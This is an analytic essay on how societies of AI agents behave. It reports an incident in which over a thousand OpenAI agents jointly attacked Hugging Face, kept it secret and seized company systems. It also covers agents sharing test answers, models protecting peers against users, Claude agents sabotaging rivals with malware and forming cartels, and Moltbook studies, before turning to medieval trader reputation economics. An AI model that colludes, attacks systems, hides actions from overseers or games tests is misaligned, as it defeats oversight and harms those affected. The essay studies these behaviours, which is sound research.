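The agents also influenced one another. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. Patel compared this to people joining a riot, which they can do without having identical brains. To separate influence from shared training, researchers would have to put copies of a model in the same position without letting them see what the others did. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

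A second case shows that the July meeting was not a unique accident. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes how agents using 3,700 names posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, some of them to share test answers. The newsletter Import AI (2026) concluded that agents will increasingly find ways to communicate and form such groups as they become more capable. That may be right, but both groups came from one developer, so they may reflect the same training habits. Two groups from unrelated developers would be better evidence of a general tendency.

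### "Grown independently"

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that humans check one another partly because they are "grown independently". Agents that run the same model from similar instructions are more like "one guy, really", he said, so if one decides to join a conspiracy, the rest probably will too. Cotra asked him to imagine 1,200 copies of himself in separate rooms, all facing execution. An observer who saw what one copy did could infer a great deal about the others.

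Simple arithmetic supports Patel. If two reviewers each miss one problem in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they are copies that miss the same problems, the second reviewer adds nothing. A court in which one model plays every part would have this weakness. The investigators faced the same risk when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of a group that included agents running the same model. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

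Correlation also makes some rare faults more serious. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* uses the July attack to argue that a fault can be dangerous even if it appears only in unusual situations, which few agents might be expected to meet at once. OpenAI gave a large number of agents impossible tasks at the same time, and those that found one another responded in much the same way, whereas hundreds of employees at a company would rarely all develop the same fault at once.

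Patel's phrase "one guy" overstates the contrast between people and the agents. People are not fully independent, since armies and religious orders deliberately train their members to respond alike. The agents also differed in how they acted: one refused to attack, one vetoed another's email, 49903 withdrew, and several quarrelled. They had the same weights, but their different tasks, budgets and histories were enough to produce some dissent. About 5% of the attackers ran a different model, so cooperation did not require identical models.

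Correlation could also work in people's favour. If a developer trained a model to report attacks like this one, most of its copies might do so, and an attack involving 1,200 of them would be very hard to keep secret. The silence in July came from 1,200 runs of almost the same model, so it is mostly evidence about that model and only weak evidence about models with different training. If 1,200 people from different backgrounds had all kept quiet, we could learn something about people in general.

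### Were they civilizations?

Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast describes three successive secret "civilizations" at OpenAI. The first began in May, while the company was training the research model, and ended in early July when OpenAI repaired the software service and unknowingly wiped the agents' messages. The second was the group that attacked Hugging Face. The third formed after 13 July and gained control of part of OpenAI's own computer systems.

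Some readers objected that the agents, like other computer programs, were "not civilizations nor do they have desires". Patel answered that the danger is the same whatever the agents are called. He also argued that their behaviour is impossible to understand without words such as intention and collaboration, and that he would readily call aliens who behaved this way a civilization.

Saying that an agent wanted a passing score, or that it promised to run an experiment, helps predict what it did next and does not require the agent to be conscious. The objection to desires is therefore hard to sustain if it is meant to rule out all talk of goals. Cotra argued that human terms fit fairly well because models first learn concepts such as sacrifice by imitating human writing, then train on difficult tasks that reward them for pursuing goals. She also warned that their drives are in many ways alien.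 An agent that gave up a test score may have felt nothing like the love a soldier may feel for comrades, so the word "sacrifice" can mislead if it suggests that feeling.

"Civilization" is harder to defend, although knowledge did outlast the agents that produced it. A later group found the old message board and adopted the practice of signing messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test on 19 July, agents running another model found and used material that earlier ones had left behind. But the group Patel calls the second civilization lasted about five days. Its members depended entirely on OpenAI for computing power and played no part in raising their successors, which OpenAI launched for its own purposes. Many of the members stopped at once on 12 July, and investigators could not determine why.

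The word "civilization" also affects forecasts because it suggests what to compare the agents with. It may make readers think of Rome and expect slow growth, wars of succession and eventual decline, whereas "computer programs" may make them expect a fault that an engineer can fix. Comparing the agents to a crowd, a company or a prison gang would create other expectations. It is safer to describe what the agents did, such as delegating work and obeying vetoes, and then ask what caused each behavior.

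### One agent or 1,200?

Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, looks like a forest of about 47,000 trees. Its trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system, so biologists also describe it as one organism. Both counts are useful, because a storm can blow down one trunk and leave the next standing, but a disease to which Pando has no genetic resistance could threaten every trunk.

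One can also count the OpenAI agents by run, by team or by set of weights. There were about 1,200 runs, each with its own memory and score. Each team consisted of agents that had the same task and called one another exact duplicates. There were two sets of weights, one of which produced most of the behaviour. A person normally has one body, one memory and one character, so counting any of these gives the same number of people.

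An agent's view of what it is might also change as it talks to other agents. *When models identify as a swarm* applies *The Artificial Self*, research on AI identity by Douglas and colleagues, to the July incident. The essay argues that if users' assumptions influence what an AI identifies with, messages from other AIs probably do so even more. An agent that reads hundreds of posts about "the collective" may start to see itself as a member, and its own posts may then persuade the next newcomer that it is one too.

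This would help explain why some agents put the group first, but the evidence is thin. The agents often wrote "we", which suggests a group, but many used it to mean a single run, as when the agent with a large budget worried that a sacrifice would forfeit "our chance". On the German wiki, agents called themselves a "swarm" in only three of 18,000 posts and still shared answers. They did not need to think of themselves as a swarm to share answers, though they might need something more to give up their own scores.

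How many agents to count therefore depends on what one wants to predict. For questions about knowledge, mistakes and quarrels over shared files, there were 1,200 agents, and what we know about human organisations is a reasonable guide. They had to send one another 70,000 messages and files because no agent knew what another had discovered. For the chance that an agent would inform on the others, the number of independent decisions was probably much closer to two, the number of models involved. Even then, the copies did not all decide alike, since one refused to join the attack.

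## Agents with different owners on shared platforms

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for one company, and nearly all of them ran one model. A society of agents that buy, sell and negotiate for the public would have thousands of owners and many models. The closest example so far is Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, but its members are AI agents.

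### Who was posting

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation and risk on the site, owners write files that set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Once an owner adds Moltbook, the agent regularly fetches a checklist from the site and works through it, reading the feed and possibly commenting or posting.

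The early posts were strange enough to make news around the world. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. In *Into the mist*, Clark compared the site to a Reddit where 90% of the posters were "aliens pretending to be humans". But when Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts from the first month for *MoltNet*, they found that 57% were entries in a token-trading scheme. On 9 February the share was 96%.

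Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reported that the security firm Wiz had traced them to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each, and that the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person running a script. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented in the first eight months. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Some of these agents shared owners, so the site probably had far fewer separate interests than agents.

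### Comments without conversations

The agents wrote a great deal but rarely held conversations. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the original poster never joined in. In 85.6%, no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

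Over a longer period, De Marzo and colleagues found somewhat more conversation. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, only 13% consisted entirely of direct replies to the post, and the typical discussion was three levels deep. Larger discussions had more branches but were hardly any deeper. They also found that, as on human sites, a few posts attracted most of the comments. A ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter.

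These similarities are weak evidence that the agents have human-like motives. Moltbook copied Reddit's design, and a feed that puts popular posts first will concentrate attention on them whether the readers are humans or agents. Instructions explain some of the other behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes and examine what followed each one. New limits on posting had an immediate effect. Advice to upvote good posts had almost no effect until upvoting became a step in the checklist. An agent that comments because commenting is on a checklist has no particular reason to return for the answer.

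### Norms and influence

Feng and colleagues are more willing to compare the agents with a human community. They grouped similar posts in 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a recognisable convention. The model found at least one clear convention in 69% of the communities. When posts about a token-trading scheme flooded the site, 305 of the 886 posts that discussed it in communities meant for other topics were complaints, including some from communities that the flood had not reached.

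Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement, which seems too strong. An agent loses nothing by complaining, and agents hardly used the site's penalty, the downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 99.1% of posts never received one. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) applies a stricter standard to the holds and vetoes of OpenAI's agents. To establish that a norm was enforced, researchers would have to examine how consistently agents complied and how others responded to violations.

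The agents also had little visible influence on what others wrote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared agents' posts before and after they commented on another agent's post. An agent's later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than chance would predict. Agents also did not write more of the kinds of posts that had earned them upvotes, and no agent stayed influential for long.

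Feng and colleagues found that agents, particularly the popular ones, posted more after their most successful post than before it. Approval may therefore affect how much an agent writes without affecting what it writes. But an agent's most successful post may tend to come early, when the site was attracting the most attention, and most of its other posts would then come later even if votes had no effect on it.

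### How much the owners decided

People may have come up with some of the most famous posts on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how often owners intervened. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post will disrupt that pattern. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans, and left the rest undecided. None of six viral topics clearly began with an autonomous agent.

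This method can mistake a fast program for a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting, and treated the irregularity as a sign of automation. One agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, too short for a human. Li supports the classification with evidence from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing came back first, which suggests their owners were paying attention but doesn't establish who wrote the posts. Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence either, because an agent on a perfect schedule still follows the personality its owner wrote.

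*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked 30,076 agents and included interviews with owners. A typical agent's posts became less varied over the weeks. A minority stayed varied, and their owners tended to value originality and feed them unusual material. One owner, who had discussed books with his agent at length, said, "I gave my agent a library card." The owner of a more repetitive agent did not much care what it said as long as it earned points. Lai and colleagues did not assign owners to agents at random, so they can't be sure that the owners caused the difference, though it is plausible that they did.

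Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no full society of AI agents exists yet. By their definition, such a society is a large population of autonomous agents that interact over time, follow common rules, and have objectives of their own, which may be their users' objectives. Moltbook has a large population, but its public records do not show what most agents were trying to achieve or who was making the decisions. It therefore helps little in predicting how agents will behave when their owners' interests conflict.

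### Conventions without a leader

In a laboratory, researchers can control agents' goals and instructions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put language models in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent had access only to its own last few rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group.

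The groups still settled on a single name. Some names won more often than chance, even when individual agents had no initial preference for them. Testing agents one at a time would therefore have missed this bias.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. The number required ranged from a few per cent of the population to more than half, depending on the model and the name the group had already adopted. In a similar experiment with people, published in 2018, Damon Centola, Baronchelli and colleagues found a threshold of about 25%. So a committed minority can overturn a convention among agents, as it can among people, but the human threshold is a poor guide to how many agents are needed.

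These conventions probably form for much the same reason among people and agents. Everyone gains by matching, so a name that becomes more common than the others tends to remain so. Drivers keep to one side of the road for the same reason. But nobody in this game can gain by breaking an established convention on their own, so we can't infer from the results whether agents will respect a rule, such as a property right, when they would benefit from breaking it.

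### One model or several

Models behave very differently in games that tempt them to cheat. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes gave 12 copies of one model some resources and let them donate to one another. The recipient got two units for each unit donated. The richest half of the group survived into the next generation, and new agents could learn from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over the generations and did better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. Claude also made good use of an option to give up resources to punish others, while the other two models did not.

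*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, tested whether agents could share a resource without destroying it. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The agents can each take 10 tons every month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left will grow back to 100. If they each take 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50, too little to repeat the catch. The agents could talk between catches, but even the best of 15 models kept the resource going for a full year in fewer than 54% of runs.

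A 2025 replication by Pedro Curvo and colleagues extended the experiment to groups of different models. Stronger models led weaker ones to behave more like them, so a mixed group's behavior was not the average of its members' behavior. This is encouraging if the most influential models are also the most cooperative.

Generous agents can do badly in other mixed groups. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile settings, where doing so badly hurt their results. Google's Gemini models exploited opponents that cooperated too readily, and Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a betrayal. Unlike the agents at the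 lake, these players could not discuss their actions, which may partly explain why good behaviour spread less.

All these models are now old, and their rankings may not hold for current ones. The finding that the mix of models matters is more likely to hold. Knowing how groups of a single model behave isn't enough to predict what will happen when customers bring different models to the same market.

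### Protecting other models, and sabotaging them

Kokotajlo expected AIs to act together despite having different users and owners. Some evidence for this comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which tested whether models would protect another model against their users' wishes. All eight did so to some extent:

| Developer | Models that protected another model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT 5.2 |
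| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 |

The tendency appears in models from six developers, so it is not a quirk of one company's training. But this does not establish that models protect those from other developers. Claude and Gemini might each protect other instances of themselves but not each other. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on protection across developers, and anyone relying on one company's model to supervise another's would need to know whether it occurs.

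Fortune (2026) reports two explanations from the researchers. Models may have picked up from their training data a human habit of protecting others, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The explanations overlap, since an aversion to harm could also come from human writing.

Agents sometimes attack one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an experiment in which Anthropic had several Claude agents work in the same codebase with slightly different goals. For example, two agents might have to convert the code to different programming languages. The agents had no reason to dislike one another, but their tasks were incompatible. They often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

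These results are consistent, because in the first case a model protected another from people, while in the second the other agent was the obstacle. Agents with different owners will often be in the second situation, for example when two firms want the same contract. Any solidarity between models would then conflict with the tasks their owners had given them, and neither study measured which would prevail.

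### What agents learned from people

History may be a better guide to AI agents than to other non-human groups because the agents learned from historical records. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that large AI models are best compared to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. These all let people use what others have learned. A language model does this by summarising and recombining an enormous amount of human writing.

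Evans and colleagues describe every parameter of a model as a "compressed residue" of human communication. On this view, agents can draw on the millions of descriptions they have read of how people use contracts, votes and courts, and how these fail, instead of inventing them from nothing. OpenAI's agents used vetoes and a precedent without anyone telling them to, and Moltbook's agents produced a religion and a currency within weeks. Agents that had not learned from human writing would be unlikely to choose the same forms.

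This is a substantial reply to the objection that agents can be copied or need not die. Those differences may change which institutions suit agents, but agents will probably still start from human ones, just as settlers in a new country usually begin with the laws they know. If two agents both know what a deposit or an arbitrator is, each can expect the other to know it too. Such shared concepts could serve as the focal points that Goldstein feared AIs would lack.

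Some social habits may also reappear in AI agents because they are useful. Evans and colleagues report that when developers reward reasoning models only for correct answers, the models' reasoning begins to resemble an argument among several voices that question and check its claims. This suggests that debate helps solve problems whoever is doing it, although the models' training data already included a vast number of human debates.

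However, the view of models as cultural technologies gives less support to forecasts about motives. Farrell and colleagues compare models with libraries and markets because they doubt that models are intelligent agents in their own right. A library that holds histories of revolutions does not share the revolutionaries' motives. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to pursue goals, so the comparison fits present agents less well. But that training may also make agents behave differently from people in the historical record.

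The three models in the donation game had probably learned from much of the same text, yet their societies developed very differently. Training on what people have written about cooperation evidently did not determine whether a model would cooperate.

### Separating imitation from incentives

An agent can write like a property owner without having anything to lose. An agent on Moltbook might complain about theft as a robbed shopkeeper would, but it would not go hungry afterwards. Assadi's argument depends on agents acting differently because they fear loss. Records of agents discussing property, or even founding a bank, do not show that they have this fear.

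An agent that retaliates because it is copying an angry person can still do harm, and it is hard to predict when it will retaliate. People retaliate more readily when they have little to lose or are likely to deter a second attack, while an agent repeating a familiar story might retaliate regardless of what it could lose. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) similarly leaves open whether the extreme inequality in Moltbook's upvotes comes from norms in the agents' training text or from incentives on the platform.

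Researchers can test whether agents keep a rule out of habit or because of the penalty by changing the consequences and leaving the wording alone. In an invented example, agents keep 90% of their promises when cheating brings a fine. Researchers then make cheating profitable without announcing it, and give the agents time to find out. If the agents still keep 90%, they are probably following a habit. If the figure drops to 40%, the fine was the reason they kept many of their promises. Lee and colleagues cite a real experiment along these lines, in which Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had language models run competing firms in a simulated market. The models tended to collude, and strict enforcement was necessary to curb it. A written ban on its own made no reliable difference, although the models had surely read that price-fixing is illegal.

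Researchers can also change the wording of a task while keeping the consequences of each action the same. They could describe the same market as an exchange of meaningless symbols, with no mention of firms, prices or law. If agents still develop something like property rights, the structure of the problem is probably responsible. If they do so only when the instructions use familiar words, they are more likely to be repeating what they have read. The naming game comes fairly close to this kind of test, because agents can't learn from history books which name their group should choose.

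A third test is to change the agents' training. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Claude agents in a business simulation lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened their rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. The model's training data presumably still described cartels, and forming one could still have been profitable. So neither written accounts of human behaviour nor the opportunity for profit was enough to produce the behaviour without those two kinds of training.

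The most informative test of agents with different owners would put the owners' money at stake. Researchers would need to know each agent's instructions, assign models and goals at random, and let some agents gain by breaking a rule that the others rely on. They could then see whether agents punish a cheat when doing so costs their own owner money, and whether they are more lenient if the cheat runs the same model as they do. Researchers cannot learn either from the complaints about spam on Moltbook, because complaining was free and the agents' instructions were mostly private.

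## Medieval merchants' agents and how to choose a precedent

Until researchers run experiments with real money at stake, forecasters will keep comparing AI agents with people, and critics will keep answering that AI is different. *But AI is Different*, a blog post, objects that this answer can't be refuted, because people can reject any comparison by imagining an AI too different for it to apply. Barnett had made the opposite complaint, that people choose analogies that suggest the picture they want.

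One of the post's examples is the argument that people may be able to control AIs because they have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. The usual answer is that slaves had human goals and limited power, and a superintelligence might not have human goals or be limited in that way. Another example is about AIs that improve themselves. The post argues that current systems don't do this, because progress depends on building more computers. It adds that believers in self-improvement answer that a smarter system would find a way around the shortage of computers.

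The post identifies three moves critics make in such answers. They can place the future AI outside every reference class, so that no past frequency applies to it. They can assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle. Or they can find a disanalogy whenever they need one, because nobody has described the future system in enough detail to rule it out. The post argues that people who share the same facts put the risk from AI at 1% or at 50% because they hold beliefs that no observation can change.

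It adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be worse. A commenter that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent replied that this applies equally to people who are confident that AI is like something in the past. If the evidence doesn't show which class AI belongs to, it doesn't support the sceptics either.

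Another commenter argued that some questions have no usable data. The history of earlier technologies may be a good guide to how quickly businesses adopt AI, but it is little help in predicting whether AI will automate all intellectual work, since nobody had a clear account of how electricity or television could do that. The commenter saw no good alternative to reasoning from concepts when estimating the chance that humans lose power to AI, and accepted that such reasoning often goes wrong.

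The post's charge is fair when the difference is only a matter of degree in some imagined future system, but much weaker when a critic names a property that someone can check. The Institute for Law & AI describes such a dispute over copyright. People suing the makers of image generators called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Others replied that the systems store no such copies, which is a claim a court can investigate.

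Even the example about self-improvement can be partly checked against evidence, because AI companies can measure the share of their own research that agents complete without help, and whether that share is rising.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with earlier technologies, partly because its effects arrive gradually. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. That is true, but the objection is hard to test, and forecasters can't use it until someone specifies what the difference is and what effects it will have.

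### Lists before lessons

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, suggested a way to avoid careless comparisons. They advised that before people draw any lesson, they should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they only presume. They should then list how the present and past cases are alike and how they differ.

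One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. A new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. They knew the virus had spread among recruits at one camp, but not whether it would spread further. Many people presumed that if it did, it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. The two viruses were similar, but doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came.

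Russell Alexander, a doctor on the government's advisory panel, had asked what new evidence would persuade his colleagues to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it at once. Neustadt and May recommend asking such questions routinely. Doing so is also a good answer to the objection that the claim "AI is different" can't be refuted. Anyone who makes that claim, or who says AI agents will behave like merchants or conquistadors, should be able to name a result that would count against their view.

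Lists don't help much if people have already made up their minds. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used history in 1965, when they decided to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He found that the Korean War influenced President Lyndon Johnson most. It suggested that the United States could save a non-communist state from its communist neighbour, but that China would intervene if the Americans went too far. In Khong's view, this explains why Johnson chose gradual escalation over harsher options. George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out that South Korea had faced an open invasion and had a much more stable government. He thought France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was the better guide. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo on how America's position differed from France's. Each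 man could find differences in the comparison he disliked. Khong concluded that officials tended to choose analogies for surface likeness and keep them despite contrary evidence.

For AI agents that do business for distant owners, the lists might begin as follows. We know that owners can easily copy, rename and replace an agent. It is unclear whether an agent will behave better to protect future business. Many proposals rely on the assumption that customers will check agents' records and avoid agents that have cheated. The uncertain item is a good place to start looking for a precedent, because people have faced the same problem when they sent goods to places they could not watch.

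### The traders of the Cairo Geniza

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how to use a precedent. Its one advantage is that someone has described its mechanism precisely enough that we can change its parts.

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants whom historians call the Maghribi traders did business across the Mediterranean. They came from North Africa west of Egypt and from Muslim Sicily and Spain. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could send goods to Palermo and have another trader sell them there as his agent. The merchant couldn't see the sale, so the agent might report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Almost everything historians know about these arrangements comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Fustat for discarded papers that might contain the name of God. The papers include hundreds of business letters.

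In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), the economic historian Avner Greif defends a theory he first published in 1989. He argues that the traders kept their agents honest mainly by passing on news about them. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect the others to avoid him too.

Suppose that honest work pays an agent 10 a period, and that after each period there is a 90% chance that his career continues. Honest work is then worth

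10 + 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

An agent can gain 50 by cheating once, or 100 over his career by staying honest. If no merchant ever hires a cheat again, he stays honest. If another merchant will hire him straight away, he keeps the 50 and still has a 90% chance of a career worth 100. He then cheats, because cheating is worth 50 + 90 = 140, more than the 100 from honesty.

Even a merchant who lost nothing to a cheat, and feels no anger on the victim's behalf, has a reason to avoid hiring him, because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Greif assumes that all agents are equally inclined to cheat, so an earlier theft doesn't reveal a worse character, but a known cheat has less to lose by cheating again. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a merchant will need the same agent next period, but an agent with a good name always finds another merchant while his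 career lasts. If he earns *w* a period, honesty is worth 10*w* to him, so any pay above 5 makes it better than taking 50. A known cheat has no other merchant to turn to, so honesty is worth only *w* / (1 − 0.5) = 2*w* to him, and a merchant would have to pay him more than 25 to keep him honest.

This works only if merchants expect one another to refuse to hire a cheat. If everyone expects other merchants to ignore the theft, a cheat has as much to lose by stealing again as any other agent, so an uninvolved merchant has no reason to refuse him. Greif thinks the Maghribis held the first expectation, while the traders of twelfth-century Genoa held something closer to the second and relied more on courts.

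The letters contain episodes that fit Greif's theory. People accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling another Maghribi's money. He complained that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, he cleared his name but still had little success finding associates. In another letter, a trader in Palermo sold an associate's pepper too cheaply and later sold his own at a better price. He shared the gain with the associate, although he had no legal duty to and planned to deal with him less in future. Greif argues that the trader did this to keep his good name with everyone else.

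### Reputation or courts?

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, economists then at Cambridge, rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They pointed out that the traders registered partnerships in court, sued over debts in Jewish courts and sometimes took cases to Muslim judges. In some disputes the authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The traders also had Muslim partners, and the threat of exclusion from a Maghribi group should not have deterred those partners from cheating.

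Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news travelled well enough. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders accused one another of spreading lies, and one told his partner that he would never have gone into business with him if he had listened to what people said. Merchants also had a reason to make false accusations when they could win compensation.

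If an agent can cheat in two successive periods before anyone hears, he expects to make 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95, slightly less than he would by staying honest. If he can cheat in three, he expects about 136, which is more than he would make honestly. The objection about letters is therefore serious only if news took a long time compared with the length of a typical job.

In his first reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif objected that many of the legal actions his critics cited had nothing to do with trade. In the later reply, he counted the agency disputes in his critics' sources and found four in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He also found that only six to ten of at least 550 partners and agents were Muslims, or less than 2%. In Genoa, by contrast, outsiders sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents.

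The argument sometimes depends on how one word is translated. Edwards and Ogilvie held that Abūn's accusers had spoken in a court of law, because the English translation has "court". Greif answered that the original has *majlis*, which can mean any hall where people gather. In another dispute, a merchant in Fustat appealed to a court several times without success, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what his Tunisian agent had done. Greif takes this as proof that reputation had more force than the courts. But the merchant made the threat in a court document, so the episode also fits the view that traders used reputation and the courts together.

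In the final version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that a network of trusted associates had helped to enforce agreements. They still denied that it was exclusive or had a definite membership, and said that the traders relied on both reputation and law. They also argued that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to show how much the courts mattered. Greif complained that they had changed their view of the evidence but kept their conclusion.

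Greif has the better case on numbers, since a few Muslim partners don't refute a claim about what was usual. But the small number of lawsuits is ambiguous. It could mean that courts were useless against dishonest agents, or that the threat of a lawsuit was usually enough. The theory of exclusion has the same problem, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. Bernstein, in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, argues that the critics' facts leave Greif's central insight intact if we think of the traders as a social network.

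The arithmetic is valid whatever happened in Palermo, but the dispute limits what the precedent can support. If the traders relied on courts as well as reputation, their success is weak evidence that reputation alone would be enough in a market where nobody can sue.

### Names that owners can discard

Suppose a firm runs an AI agent that buys supplies for customers. Like the merchant in Fustat, the customers can't easily tell what the agent paid. The firm receives the agent's earnings. As before, honest work earns 10 a period, cheating once earns 50, and the business has a 90% chance of continuing.

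A Maghribi trader could not easily take on a new identity, because his family, birthplace and way of writing identified him. The firm, however, can close its agent's account and open another under a new name. If customers hire the newcomer at once, cheating is worth 140 again, even though they would all refuse to deal with the old name.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem in more detail. In each period, an agent can work honestly or take a single large gain, lose its reputation and start again from a worse position. Whether it stays honest depends on how much it can take, how much it loses by starting again and how long a new reputation takes to build.

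In the simple example, a fee of more than 40 for each new name would make honesty the better choice. A rule that a new agent gets no work for its first six periods would also do this, since the firm would then expect 50 + 100 × 0.9⁷, or about 98, from cheating. But customers can't tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, so beginners would have to wait too, which would reduce the value to them of entering the market from 100 to about 53.

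A deposit is less wasteful. If the firm forfeits 41 when its agent cheats, and gets the money back otherwise, it has no reason to cheat. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also raise the cost of honest work. If tying up the 41 costs 2% a period, honest income falls from 10 to about 9.2. The deposit is still just large enough, but a firm with little capital may be unable to compete. Many Maghribi traders already had something like a deposit. By Greif's count, 71% of the regular traders worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% in Genoa, so other traders could withhold money they owed a suspected cheat.

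A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because customers trust a well-regarded agent with more of their money. Suppose the firm's success raises its honest income from 10 to 15 a period and the amount it could steal from 50 to 200. Honest work is now worth 150 in total, so the firm gains more by stealing the 200, even if it can never return. This could happen to a human trader too, but the danger is greater with software, because one agent can take on thousands of customers in a week and the amount it holds can grow much faster than its fees.

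### A reputation shared by every copy

Customers might judge the model instead of the individual agent. Suppose 1,000 firms each run one agent on the same model, and customers can't tell the agents apart. Each firm's future business is worth 90, or 90,000 in all. If one firm's agent cheats and the scandal permanently drives away 1% of the business, the firms lose 900 together. The firm that cheated loses only 0.9 of this and keeps the 50 it gained by cheating. Cheating is therefore worth about 139 to that firm, far more than honesty.

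If the developer earns a fee of 1 from each agent in each period, its future fees are worth 9,000. The same scandal costs it 90, and it gets no share of the stolen 50. A shared reputation therefore weakens each owner's reason to be honest but strengthens the developer's reason to train every copy not to cheat. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the training or the owner's instructions influence the agent's behavior more.

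Shared weights also make news of cheating more useful. In Greif's model, merchants learn nothing about an agent's character from a theft. But if an AI agent cheats, other agents with the same model and similar instructions would probably do the same in its position. A customer who heard about the cheating would therefore learn something about agents elsewhere that had never done anything wrong.

But customers may not know from a name what they are dealing with. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes an agent as an assembly of a model, instructions, tools and memory, any of which its owner can replace. An agent may earn a good record with one model and then run on a cheaper one under the same name. Customers would then rely on evidence about a system that no longer exists. Listing each change of model or instructions in the record would help, but customers would have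 less evidence about the current combination.

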